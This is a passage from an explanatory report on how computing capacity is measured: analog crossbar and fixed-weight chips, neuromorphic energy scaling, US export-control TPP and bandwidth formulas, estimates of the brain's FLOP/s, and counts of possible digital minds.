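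The cells are also imprecise, because their conductances differ from the intended values and drift over time. If every cell is off by a random 5% and all the products in a column of 1,000 have the same sign and size, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.16%. In a neural network, many products are positive and many negative, so the total may be much smaller than the sum of their sizes. With random signs, the typical error is about 5% of the typical total.

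Reducing such errors can make an analog chip much slower. HERMES, a 64-core research chip from IBM, performs 63.1 trillion operations per second when it reads each array in one step and 16.1 trillion when it uses four steps for higher precision, according to Katti and colleagues. Even the faster rate is 0.4 trillion operations per second for each square millimetre of chip, compared with 2.4 trillion for the H100 at its dense 8-bit rate. Some of that gap is due to HERMES's older manufacturing process.

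Katti and colleagues attribute the limits of chips like HERMES mainly to variation between cells and the small number of weights that fit in a given area, and less to the energy used by converters. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest programmable arrays at about a million parameters, and whole chips at fewer than 100 million. A model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 80 such chips.

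Building bigger arrays may not improve energy efficiency. Wright and colleagues estimated the energy a large array with fixed weights would need to multiply one list of numbers by its matrix, and the result depended heavily on assumptions about the wiring. They think wire losses would eventually dominate and grow with the fourth power of the number of rows. If so, doubling both the rows and columns would let an array store four times as many weights, but each multiplication would take sixteen times as much energy.

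Rewriting the weights also takes considerable time and energy. In some cells, a pulse of heat switches a material between a crystalline and a disordered state, while others grow and break tiny conducting filaments. Writing often takes higher voltages than reading and may need repeated checks and corrections, and the cells wear out after too many writes. Training changes the weights repeatedly, so engineers usually train the network on GPUs and then copy the weights to the crossbar. Crossbars are also poorly suited to the attention mechanism of a language model, which multiplies intermediate results by other intermediate results. A crossbar could do this only by writing new values into its cells for every token.

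### What a crossbar's peak rate measures

Suppose an array has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of 4-bit cells and takes 100 nanoseconds to read, including the conversions. The read time is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Each read does a million MACs, or 2 million operations, so the array's rate is

2 × 10^6 operations ÷ 10^-7 s = 2 × 10^13 operations per second.

A conventional processor doing the same work without reusing weights would have to fetch all the array's weights, half a megabyte, every 100 nanoseconds. That is 5 terabytes per second, more than the memory bandwidth of an H100. In the crossbar, the weights stay in place and only inputs and outputs move. At 8 bits each, they total 2,000 bytes per read, or 20 gigabytes per second. This is 250 times less than the processor's weight traffic, and that ratio grows in proportion to the length of the array's sides.

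A language model with 100 billion parameters would fill 100,000 of these arrays. Together they would have a nominal peak of 2 × 10^18 operations per second, which is 57 times the 4-bit peak of a Rubin GPU. But if the system serves 1,000 tokens per second and each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, it does 2 × 10^14 operations per second, or 0.01% of its peak. Each array does one 100-nanosecond read per token and is idle for the rest of that token's millisecond.

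A single Rubin GPU could do this job. With 4-bit weights, the model is 50 gigabytes, which the GPU can read 384 times a second. A batch of three would therefore be enough for 1,000 tokens per second, ignoring the attention cache and the other losses described in the last section. The GPU's peak rate is less than a fiftieth of the crossbars' peak rate, and it too would be mostly idle.

Using the idle arrays would require serving many users at once. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each with four matrix multiplications that have to happen in order. One token then needs 400 reads in a row, which take 40 microseconds, so a single user could get at most 25,000 tokens per second, still only 0.25% of the peak. The system would need 400 users at different stages of the model to keep every array busy, and it would then produce 10 million tokens per second in total.

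Reading the attention cache would limit speed before the crossbars did. The cache is stored outside the crossbars, and for Llama 3 70B it takes up 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens. If this model's caches were the same size, reading one per token at 10 million tokens per second would require 13 petabytes per second, the bandwidth of nearly 700 Rubin GPUs. At 1,000 tokens per second, it would require 1.3 terabytes per second, which one GPU can easily supply.

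The peak rate of such a system is

peak rate = 2 × number of weights ÷ read time

so once the designer has settled on a type of array, the peak depends only on how many weights the system stores. GPU designers can double the memory without adding a single multiplier, but crossbar designers can't, because the memory cells are the multipliers. Nor can they store a large model in a few arrays and use them in turn, because that would mean rewriting the cells for every token. Changing the assumed read time to 10 nanoseconds would raise the peak tenfold and lower its use to 0.001%, and the users would still get their 1,000 tokens per second. For a crossbar, then, the peak rate is a measure of stored weights rather than of work done.

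The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with memory on the processor chip. The 305 Groq chips that hold a 70-billion-parameter model have a combined peak of 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If they serve 1,000 tokens per second, they use 0.24% of that peak. The buyer needs most of the chips for their memory, but each one also adds to the combined peak.

### Weights built into the hardware

A designer can avoid the difficulty of rewriting weights by making them permanent. The startup Taalas builds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into its HC1 chip during manufacturing. Wright and colleagues cite a reported speed of about 10,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times what GPUs achieve with the same model. They argue that such chips have become practical because one large model can now do many jobs and companies replace these models about once a year, which leaves time to make and sell hardware for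 each.

Fixed weights take up less room. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which a rewritable memory cell is more than ten times as large as a read-only one, which also needs no circuits for writing. But fixing the weights removes only the need to move weights. The HC1 still has to store and read an attention cache for each conversation and move intermediate results from layer to layer. Changing the weights now requires making a new chip, although a designer could leave a small share of them adjustable.

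Wright and colleagues want to go further and let a physical process do most of the network's computation. Their main example is a block of glass whose refractive index varies from point to point. Each parameter is the index of a region about a micrometre across. A pattern of light carries the input, the glass bends and mixes the light, and detectors at the far end read the result. A trillion parameters would fit in a tube with a cross-section of 1 square millimetre and a length of 1 metre. Wright and colleagues estimate that this tube could process one input every 100 nanoseconds, while a group of GPUs would take 25 milliseconds to read a model of that size from memory.

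Nobody has built this device, and the estimate is deliberately rough. Wright and colleagues warn that their estimates for the surrounding electronics may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Those electronics would handle much of the remaining data movement. The design has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, so with 8-bit values it would need to take in 100 gigabytes per second and send out the same amount.

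The design also shows how little we can learn about a physical system from its parameter count. At low intensity, light passes through glass linearly: if the input is the sum of two patterns, the output is the sum of what each would produce alone. The whole tube then only multiplies its input by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, which has 100 million entries, however many trillions of regions the glass contains. Wright and colleagues therefore rely on pulses intense enough to make the glass respond nonlinearly. It is not known how many of the trillion parameters would then be useful, or how to train them.

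### When neuromorphic hardware has an advantage

Since we learn so little about these systems from their peak rates, it may be more useful to ask how the resources they need grow with the size of the job. Aimone does this for an idealised neuromorphic machine, in which every neuron has its own circuit and every synapse its own wire.

Aimone describes a computation as a network of steps, some of which have to wait for others. Let T_1 be the total number of steps and T_∞ the number in the longest chain that has to happen in order. A conventional computer with p processors takes time that grows roughly as

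T_1/p + T_∞

and the ideal neuromorphic machine takes time proportional to T_∞, because it has a separate circuit for every step that could happen at once. A conventional computer with enough processors would get there too. The neuromorphic machine pays for its speed in space, since the whole network has to exist as hardware. It can save space by sending signals around the same loop many times, as recurrent networks do, but overall it has no general advantage in time or space.

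Energy is different. In the theory, a conventional computer spends energy on every operation and memory access in its schedule, whether or not the values have changed. The neuromorphic machine spends energy only on events, so its energy use is proportional to

the sum over all time steps of (neurons updated + synapses that carry a spike).

If a fixed share of the synapses is active at every step, this sum grows in proportion to the number of synapses times the number of steps. The conventional computer's energy use grows in the same way. The neuromorphic machine scales better only if the active share keeps shrinking as the job gets larger or longer.

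If a network with a million synapses runs for 1,000 steps and every synapse is active at every step, there are 10^9 synaptic events. If activity instead starts at 100% and falls by 1% of its current value each step, the total is about 10^8, a tenth as many. Running the network for another 1,000 steps doubles the first total and adds almost nothing to the second, so the ratio between them rises to twenty, and it keeps growing as the run gets longer.

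Sparse activity that doesn't decline also saves energy, and in practice it can save more. If a steady 1% of synapses are active, the 1,000 steps take 10^7 events, a tenth of the declining network's total. The declining network would need a job of 10,000 steps to save as much. But a steady 1% cuts the number of events a hundredfold however long the job is, so it isn't an advantage in a theory about scaling, though it is useful in engineering. Brains seem to work this way, with average firing rates that are low but never fall to zero.

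Aimone's best example is a simulation that divides an object into a grid of points and updates each one from its neighbours until the values settle. Points that have stopped changing send nothing, so activity declines as the simulation approaches its answer. Activity also declines in some simulations of random walks as the walkers finish. An ordinary neural network layer is a bad example because every input connects to every output, most connections are active each time, and activity doesn't decline as the computation proceeds. Such layers account for most of the arithmetic in today's language models, and Aimone expects no scaling advantage from running them on neuromorphic hardware unless someone redesigns them to be sparse.

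The theory simplifies both conventional and neuromorphic computers. A conventional program can also skip inactive points, though keeping track of them takes extra work. But Aimone's conventional computer can reach any part of its memory equally easily, however large the memory is, which real computers can't do. Real neuromorphic chips also differ from the ideal, since their neurons share cores and their spikes share wires. The conclusion that energy use rises with activity probably still holds, but the theory can't predict which of two actual chips will use less energy on a given job.

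### How US export rules count these chips

Export controls are a practical test of these measures, because officials have to apply the same formulas to every chip. The US formulas are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The text below is from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The latest major change to the controls, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Its summary describes new controls on data centres, chip designers and exports to five more countries, but no change to the formulas.

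The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, summed over all the chip's processing units. The bit length is that of whichever of the two multiplied numbers has more bits. If a chip supports several precisions, its TPP is the highest value among them, and only rates for dense matrices count. For a Rubin GPU, the calculation gives 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 at 4 bits, the same at 8 bits, and 64,000 at 16. Multiplying by the bit length and excluding sparse rates removes two of the tricks that inflate advertised peaks.

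Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies (pieces of silicon) in square millimetres. The area includes only dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type in advanced chips. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Memory on a logic die counts towards the area, so a die full of SRAM has a lower density than one full of multipliers. The area of a die with older, flat transistors doesn't count, so the formula gives no density for it.

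The text lists "in-memory processors" and "neural processors" among the chips it covers. But it limits the entry to chips with "digital processing units" and doesn't explain how that applies to a crossbar, which multiplies with currents and is digital only at its inputs and outputs. The bit length is also unclear for an analog cell, whose conductance can take any value in a range. A natural reading would be that bit length means the precision of the converters and of the stored weights.

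On that reading, the array in the example above does 20 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs, so its TPP is 160. A chip with 30 of these arrays would reach the threshold of 4,800 while storing only 15 megabytes of weights. One with 100 arrays would have a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H100, though it couldn't hold even a small language model. Real analog chips are much slower. HERMES would have a TPP of about 500 at 8 bits, too low for the controls to apply.

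The November rule applies the same measure to whole data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. It takes 86 Rubin GPUs to exceed that threshold. The 100,000 crossbars in the example would also exceed it, at 16 million TPP, even though one Rubin GPU could serve the same 1,000 tokens per second. With 4-bit instead of 8-bit inputs, their total would be 8 million TPP, below the threshold.

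The rules measure memory bandwidth in two ways. They control high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate product if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the package or stack. For chips exported to China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January 2026, allows officials to consider licences case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This total covers all data moving between the chip and its DRAM, inside or outside the package, except for distant DRAM that the chip reaches over connections already counted separately as interconnect bandwidth.

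A chip without DRAM would therefore have a total DRAM bandwidth of zero. The rule doesn't mention such chips, but nothing in its definition suggests otherwise. Groq's chip would have a bandwidth of zero, even though its SRAM supplies 80,000 gigabytes per second, 12 times the limit. A crossbar or a chip with fixed weights would also have zero if it had no DRAM for its attention cache. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a think tank analysis, describes the two thresholds as stand-ins for how well a chip can train advanced AI, but a zero here shows only that the chip has no DRAM.

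This gap probably matters little at present. The TPP limit still applies, and the CS-3 exceeds it many times over. Groq's listed peak rate corresponds to a TPP of about 3,000 at 16 bits, well under the limit, but a buyer would need hundreds of the chips to run one large model. Crossbars and fixed-weight chips are badly suited to training. Applicants also have to report interconnect bandwidth, and meeting the thresholds qualifies an application for review but doesn't guarantee a licence. If officials wanted to close the gap, they could count bandwidth from any memory that holds weights, which would cover Groq's SRAM. They would still have to decide whether to count a crossbar's bandwidth as the 5 terabytes per second that each array replaces or as zero, since its weights don't move.

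## What does it mean to give the human brain a FLOP/s figure?

A brain doesn't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, and officials can't look up its specifications as they can a crossbar's cell count and read time. Researchers have nonetheless been estimating its operations per second for decades. Estimates that count spikes at synapses range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain on a computer range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

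Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal probabilities based on rough calculations, and neuroscientists don't agree on the answer.

### Bricks and steel

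Carlsmith explains "enough" by comparing the brain to a steel bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the job of each steel part and conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, the question has no answer until they explain what they want to know.

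In the same way, a computer that can do the work of all the brain's parts can do the brain's tasks, but a more efficient program might do them with much less computation. The estimate would be close to the minimum needed only for tasks the brain already does about as efficiently as possible. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that some such tasks exist.

Carlsmith finds four things people might mean by the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s:

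- The FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Studying one brain can't reveal this minimum, for the same reason that studying one bridge can't.
- The FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way. The answer depends on how brain-like the method has to be, and any cut-off seems arbitrary.
- The FLOP/s needed by a program that engineers or a training process could actually find. This depends on how good they are at finding programs, which is a separate and difficult question.
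- The figure the brain would have if we rated it like a manufactured computer. Carlsmith thinks this either reduces to a question about doing tasks or raises new problems of its own.

Carlsmith's estimates come closest to answering the question about doing the tasks by any method, because a FLOP/s figure that is enough for the tasks can't be below the minimum they require. The estimates don't answer any of these questions exactly.

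### Four ways to estimate it

Carlsmith relies most on modeling the brain's mechanisms. This method adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between brain cells, and gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle's similar calculation gave 10^12 to 10^14. The retina suits this method because researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. But they don't know how much computing it takes to replicate the retina fully, and the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, though comparisons with the visual cortex suggest that a range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't far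 too low.

The brain's energy supply also limits how much it can compute. At 20 watts, the Landauer limit allows about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. (Carlsmith cites 2 × 10^22 from Anders Sandberg, who used less than half the correct value for the limit.) Converting this rate to FLOP/s requires an assumption about the number of bit erasures per FLOP. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more FLOP/s than the resulting upper bound.

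The last method measures communication instead of arithmetic. Carlsmith describes it only briefly and had not checked the estimates. The main example is *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Its estimate converts to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Recomputing the mechanistic estimate

The core of the mechanistic estimate is a multiplication:

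FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

The low value of 1 FLOP per spike assumes that a spike just adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. This needs no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be enough. The high value of 100 allows for details such as the way the current through a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates 40 FLOP. Synapses also release their chemicals somewhat randomly, but a computer can imitate simple randomness with little computation.

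The table starts from values near the middle of these ranges (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.7 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike) and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^15 |
| 10^14 synapses | 7 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 synapses | 7 × 10^15 |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 3 × 10^14 |
| 10 spikes per second | 3 × 10^16 |
| 1 FLOP per spike | 2 × 10^14 |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 2 × 10^16 |
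| 10 FLOP per synapse every millisecond, even without a spike | 3 × 10^18 |

The biggest change comes from the last row, which reflects a choice about what to count rather than uncertainty about biology. Some simulations update every synapse at every time step, while others update a synapse only when it receives a spike. Carlsmith counts only spikes, reasoning that engineers could eliminate the unnecessary computation when no spike arrives.

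The synapse count and the firing rate are less of a problem than they seem, because the brain's energy supply limits their product. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, the energy supply can support 10^15 synaptic operations per second, however many synapses there are. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that gives 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the upper half of Carlsmith's range. However, this estimate relies on a single rough figure for the energy.

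Learning requires additional computation because experience keeps changing the weights. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for it, which leaves the overall range the same to the nearest power of ten. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, makes each pass take two or three times as much computation. A more elaborate model, in which every synapse has several variables changing at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles most. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. In that case, Carlsmith's estimate for learning would be too low.

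Carlsmith adds nothing to the estimate for the brain's other signals, mainly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. For instance, a neuron may have to spike several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptides, which then drift to whole groups of cells. Leaving these signals out seems reasonable for a rough estimate, although a slow process can still be complicated.

### The cost of a neuron

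A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron spikes. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but most models update each neuron at every time step, while the calculation above counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. With the middle values in the table, an average neuron receives about 2,400 spikes a second, and a model with one-millisecond time steps updates it 1,000 times a second. Updating neurons and processing spikes at synapses therefore take similar amounts of computation, unless one operation is much more complicated than the other.

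Carlsmith collects the costs of several neuron models, which differ far more than the estimates for synapses. The totals here are for 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Time step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace negative totals with zero, as in many artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, with two equations | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes ion channels | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
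| Deep network fitted to a simulated neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of the whole cell | perhaps 10^10 | 1 ms | perhaps 10^24 |

Carlsmith uses 10^13 to 10^17 here too, and considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than is needed. Many of the experts expected simpler models to be adequate. Such models have predicted spikes fairly well in some experiments, but these often used cells in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

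Models differ in how much computation they need partly because they use different time steps. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) puts the simplest common spiking model at about 5 FLOP per step and the Hodgkin–Huxley model at about 24 times as much. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also needs shorter steps, so it requires about 240 times as many FLOP per second of brain activity.

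The compute needed to run a single neuron model also varies. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for a two-variable model run coarsely, but hundreds or thousands when it runs more accurately or with smaller time steps. At 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, 10^11 such neurons need 10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as with the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The estimate for the brain can therefore change by a factor of a hundred even when the model includes no additional biological detail.

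Dendrites are a bigger uncertainty. Simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways before they reach it. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that their branching shape limits how much this can add to the FLOP count. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and the model uses 1 FLOP to add each one and 10 FLOP for a nonlinear step at the end, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises the total only to 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total would be only about 11 times the original 1,010.

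Amodei's argument works if the model adds up all the inputs at every time step. If the model does arithmetic only for the spikes that arrive, the nonlinear steps can take most of the computation. At one spike per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses gets an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If the neuron has 100 branches that each do a 10-FLOP nonlinear step every millisecond, those steps take 1,000 FLOPs. So the argument is weaker than it seems, unless the model can also skip inactive branches.

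### Fitting a deep network to one neuron

In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London published an experiment that suggested dendrites might take a great deal of computation to model. Their paper is part of *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They sent random spikes to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a large cell in layer 5 of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond.

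Networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. One with seven layers and 128 channels per layer accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage. The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, which are synaptic receptors whose current depends on the local voltage and lasts relatively long. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith's estimate of the cost comes from the size of the seven-layer network. Its first layer looks at 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps and feeds 128 channels, and the other six layers each connect 128 channels to 128 channels over 35 steps:

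1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 9.2 million MACs per millisecond

Counting each MAC as two operations gives about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The second figure is two million times Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

But a network that can predict a neuron may not be the simplest one that can. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that smaller networks might work. They also required precise predictions of both spikes and voltage, while the brain's tasks may need much less. Their network already ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, discuss later work by Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan that uses artificial networks to speed up simulations of large circuits.

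Even if the network were the smallest possible, that wouldn't mean a neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith points out that although predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, a hurricane can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which a real neuron would be trained to do something useful that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

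Later work has found some networks that need less computation and others that need more. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that Beniaguev's network performs almost as well with four layers as with seven. It also describes a new four-layer network for a neuron with 2,200 synapses. This network has 31 million parameters instead of 9.2 million, mainly because it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds. If it uses each parameter once per step, it needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 17 times as much as the original. A whole brain would then need 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is more than the number of bits the brain has the energy to erase each second. This is probably because such networks imitate neurons inefficiently.

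*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes ELM, a much smaller model designed to resemble a neuron. It has memory values that fade at different speeds and a nonlinear step for combining inputs. With a few thousand parameters, it matches the spikes of a detailed layer 5 neuron model at millisecond resolution. If it has 5,000 parameters and uses each once per millisecond, it needs about 10^7 FLOP/s, so 10^11 neurons would need about 10^18 FLOP/s.

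That is 2,000 times less than the figure from Beniaguev's network, and the reduction comes from using a better model of the same type of cell. It is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. So the ELM neuron removes most of the case for 10^21, but it doesn't show that simple neuron models are adequate or how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) makes this easier to test by connecting ELM neurons into networks, typically with 1,024 in the main layer. If networks of simpler neurons could do the same jobs with less arithmetic, matching every detail of a cell would seem unnecessary.

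### What the figure assumes about memory

Carlsmith's estimates are for a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep all its arithmetic units busy. This isolates the arithmetic, but a chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s may lack the memory or bandwidth to do what a brain does, even if the estimate is right.

A Rubin GPU has an 8-bit peak of 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 17 times Carlsmith's preferred figure for the brain. But a brain model that stores one byte for each of 10^14 synapses needs 100 terabytes of memory, and the GPU holds only 0.3% of that. Storing the model would take about 350 GPUs, with a combined peak of 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running it at Carlsmith's figure would use less than 0.02% of that peak.

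Memory bandwidth would be less of a constraint. At 0.7 spikes per second, the 350 GPUs would have to read 70 terabytes of weights per second, about 1% of what they can read. They would also have to pass spikes to one another quickly enough, which may be harder. With 10^15 synapses, the model would need ten times as much hardware and data traffic.

Limited memory has constrained real brain simulations. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-equation neuron model, once simulated a brain whose synaptic weights would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so he had the computer regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This replaced storage with extra arithmetic, so the number of operations the simulation needed depended partly on the machine it ran on.

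### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts preferred to measure communication, partly because it is easier to count the spikes travelling between neurons than to decide how much computing each neuron does. Its unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), taken from the Graph 500 supercomputer benchmark.

The benchmark program builds a large random graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). It picks 64 nodes at random and searches outwards from each, visiting the starting node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The score is the number of edges it follows per second. The search involves very little arithmetic, so a computer's score depends mostly on how fast it can reach scattered places in memory and send messages between processors.

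If we treat the brain as a graph, with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges, a spike arriving at a synapse traverses an edge. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS).

This comparison assumes that following an edge in the benchmark is about as useful as sending a spike, though the exact timing of a spike may carry extra information. It also assumes that busy neurons have no more synapses than quiet ones, since otherwise the average synapse would receive more spikes than the average neuron sends. It leaves out communication inside neurons, including whatever dendrites do.

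The graphs also differ. The largest in the benchmark had about 2 × 10^12 nodes with an average of 32 edges each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand connections each. AI Impacts expects this to matter little because the search time depends mainly on the total number of edges. Many of the brain's connections may also be local, which would make its graph easier for a computer to search than a random one. A more basic difference is that a computer can load any graph that fits in its memory, while a brain can only use the graph formed by its own neurons.

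The TEPS estimate isn't very independent of Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, although AI Impacts describes it as a fairly independent check on estimates of the brain's computing. Both start by multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate, and they differ in how they convert the result to FLOP/s. AI Impacts found that a few supercomputers managed about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or one edge for every 590 FLOP. Converting the brain's TEPS at this rate amounts to assuming 590 FLOP per spike, but the 590 comes from how engineers balanced those supercomputers and has nothing to do with synapses. The TEPS figure is therefore more useful unconverted, as a rough minimum for the communication needed to simulate a brain spike by spike.

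In November 2014, the fastest computer on the Graph 500 list was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the range for the brain. In 2015, AI Impacts put the cost of matching the brain at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that this would fall tenfold every four years, though it was unsure of the rate. On that trend, the cost would now be about $6 to $200 an hour.

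### Counting digital minds

Some researchers now use the brain's FLOP/s figure to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like qualities the world's chips could run. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence. This definition does not settle whether they are conscious.

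One of Shiller's two approaches is a division:

minds running at once = world AI computing × share used for digital minds ÷ FLOP/s per mind

In the "moderate" scenario for 2030, the world's AI chips have a combined peak of 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. If 0.01% of this goes to digital minds and each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for a human brain, there is room for 62,000. The result is inversely proportional to the brain figure:

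| FLOP/s per mind | Minds running at once in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.2 million |
| 10^14 | 620,000 |
| 10^15 | 62,000 |
| 10^16 | 6,200 |
| 10^17 | 620 |

At 10^21 FLOP/s per mind, the same share of the chips couldn't run even one.

Shiller's overall range for 2030 is much wider, from about 60,000 to 400 million. The brain figure affects only the lower end, which would fall to about 6,000 if the figure were ten times higher and rise to about 600,000 if it were ten times lower. The upper end is based on a share of 0.1% and a small language model, Llama 2 7B, which needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to process 100 tokens per second. The main projections don't use the brain figure. They rely either on Llama 2 7B or on Shiller's other approach, which estimates how many digital minds people will want for purposes such as companionship and office work.

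A tenfold change is well within the uncertainty. Shiller suggests 10^14 FLOP/s as an alternative for the parts of the brain involved in thinking, since the cerebellum has a large fraction of the neurons but seems to matter little for having a mind. Some of the report's other benchmarks contain errors of tenfold or more. It lists 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the language model Llama 3 405B at 100 tokens per second, but by its own rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the figure should be 8 × 10^13. The listed figure makes the model look almost as computationally demanding as a human brain. The figure for a mouse brain is 10^12 FLOP/s in the text but 7 × 10^13 in a table.

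Memory may matter more than any of this. By FLOP/s alone, a Rubin GPU could run 12,500 copies of Llama 2 7B at 100 tokens per second each. But after 4,000 tokens, the GPU would have to read a 2.1-gigabyte attention cache for each copy every time it generated a token. In the hundredth of a second available per token, it can read 192 gigabytes, enough for the weights and about 88 caches, so it could run only about 88 copies, roughly 140 times fewer. Newer models have smaller caches for their size, and Shiller's low shares are partly meant to allow for chips that run below their peak. Still, a factor of 140 would use up most of that allowance.

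The brain figure matters most for Shiller's claim that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. The demand-based approach gives a median estimate of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030. If all of them ran at once and each needed as much computing as Llama 2 7B, they would use about 0.001% of the world's AI chips in the moderate scenario. They would use 0.8% at 10^15 FLOP/s each and 78% at 10^17. These shares are overestimates because most digital minds would be active only part of the time. The claim therefore seems to hold if each needs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, but computing power could easily become the limit if each needs 10^17.

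## How much information does a parameter or a synapse hold?

The brain model in the last section assumed one byte per synapse, which was only a convenient guess. Researchers have measured how precisely experience sets the size of a synapse, and how much a language model can store in each parameter. Both results are a few bits, though they measure different things.

### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

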